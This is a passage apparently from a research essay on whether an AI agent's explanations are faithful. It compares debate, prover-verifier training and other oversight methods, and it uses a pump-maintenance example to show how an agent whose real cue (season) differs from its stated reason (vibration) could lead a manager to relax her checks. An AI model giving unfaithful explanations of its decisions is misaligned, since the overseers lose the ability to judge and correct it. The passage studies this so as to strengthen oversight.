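| Debate | Passes | Fails if the opponent can point to the loose mount |
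| Prover-verifier training | Passes | Fails if the verifier has learned to spot such errors |
| Hindsight ratings | Passes | Fails once the crew opens the pump |
| Decision score | Passes | Fails if it leads to a needless repair |
| Prediction score | Fails if the cases separate vibration from season | Passes |

So the first four methods test whether the explanation is true, or at least whether it leads to a good decision, and only the last tests faithfulness. In Sukovic and Radanovic's system, the programs that argue for a treatment are separate from the policy that chose it, and nothing in the debate checks whether the policy used the same facts. Kirchner and colleagues explicitly set aside how the prover reached its answer. Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful", but they mean only that its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. The proof can still follow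 a completely different route from the solver's.

In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2025) argue that people need checkable arguments. They point out that we can't observe the processes in each other's brains, and that society works by judging the arguments people give. Their software splits a text into claims, works out which claims support or attack others, and flags any that conflict with a supplied list of facts.

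This position is reasonable for a single repair. If the bearing is worn, the company needs a new one whatever led the agent to propose it. But the manager approves plans all year, and she uses each explanation to decide how closely to check the next plan. If she believes the agent responds to vibration, she may stop listening to the pumps herself. In autumn, a bearing could then wear out without the agent proposing anything, and she would have no explanation to check.
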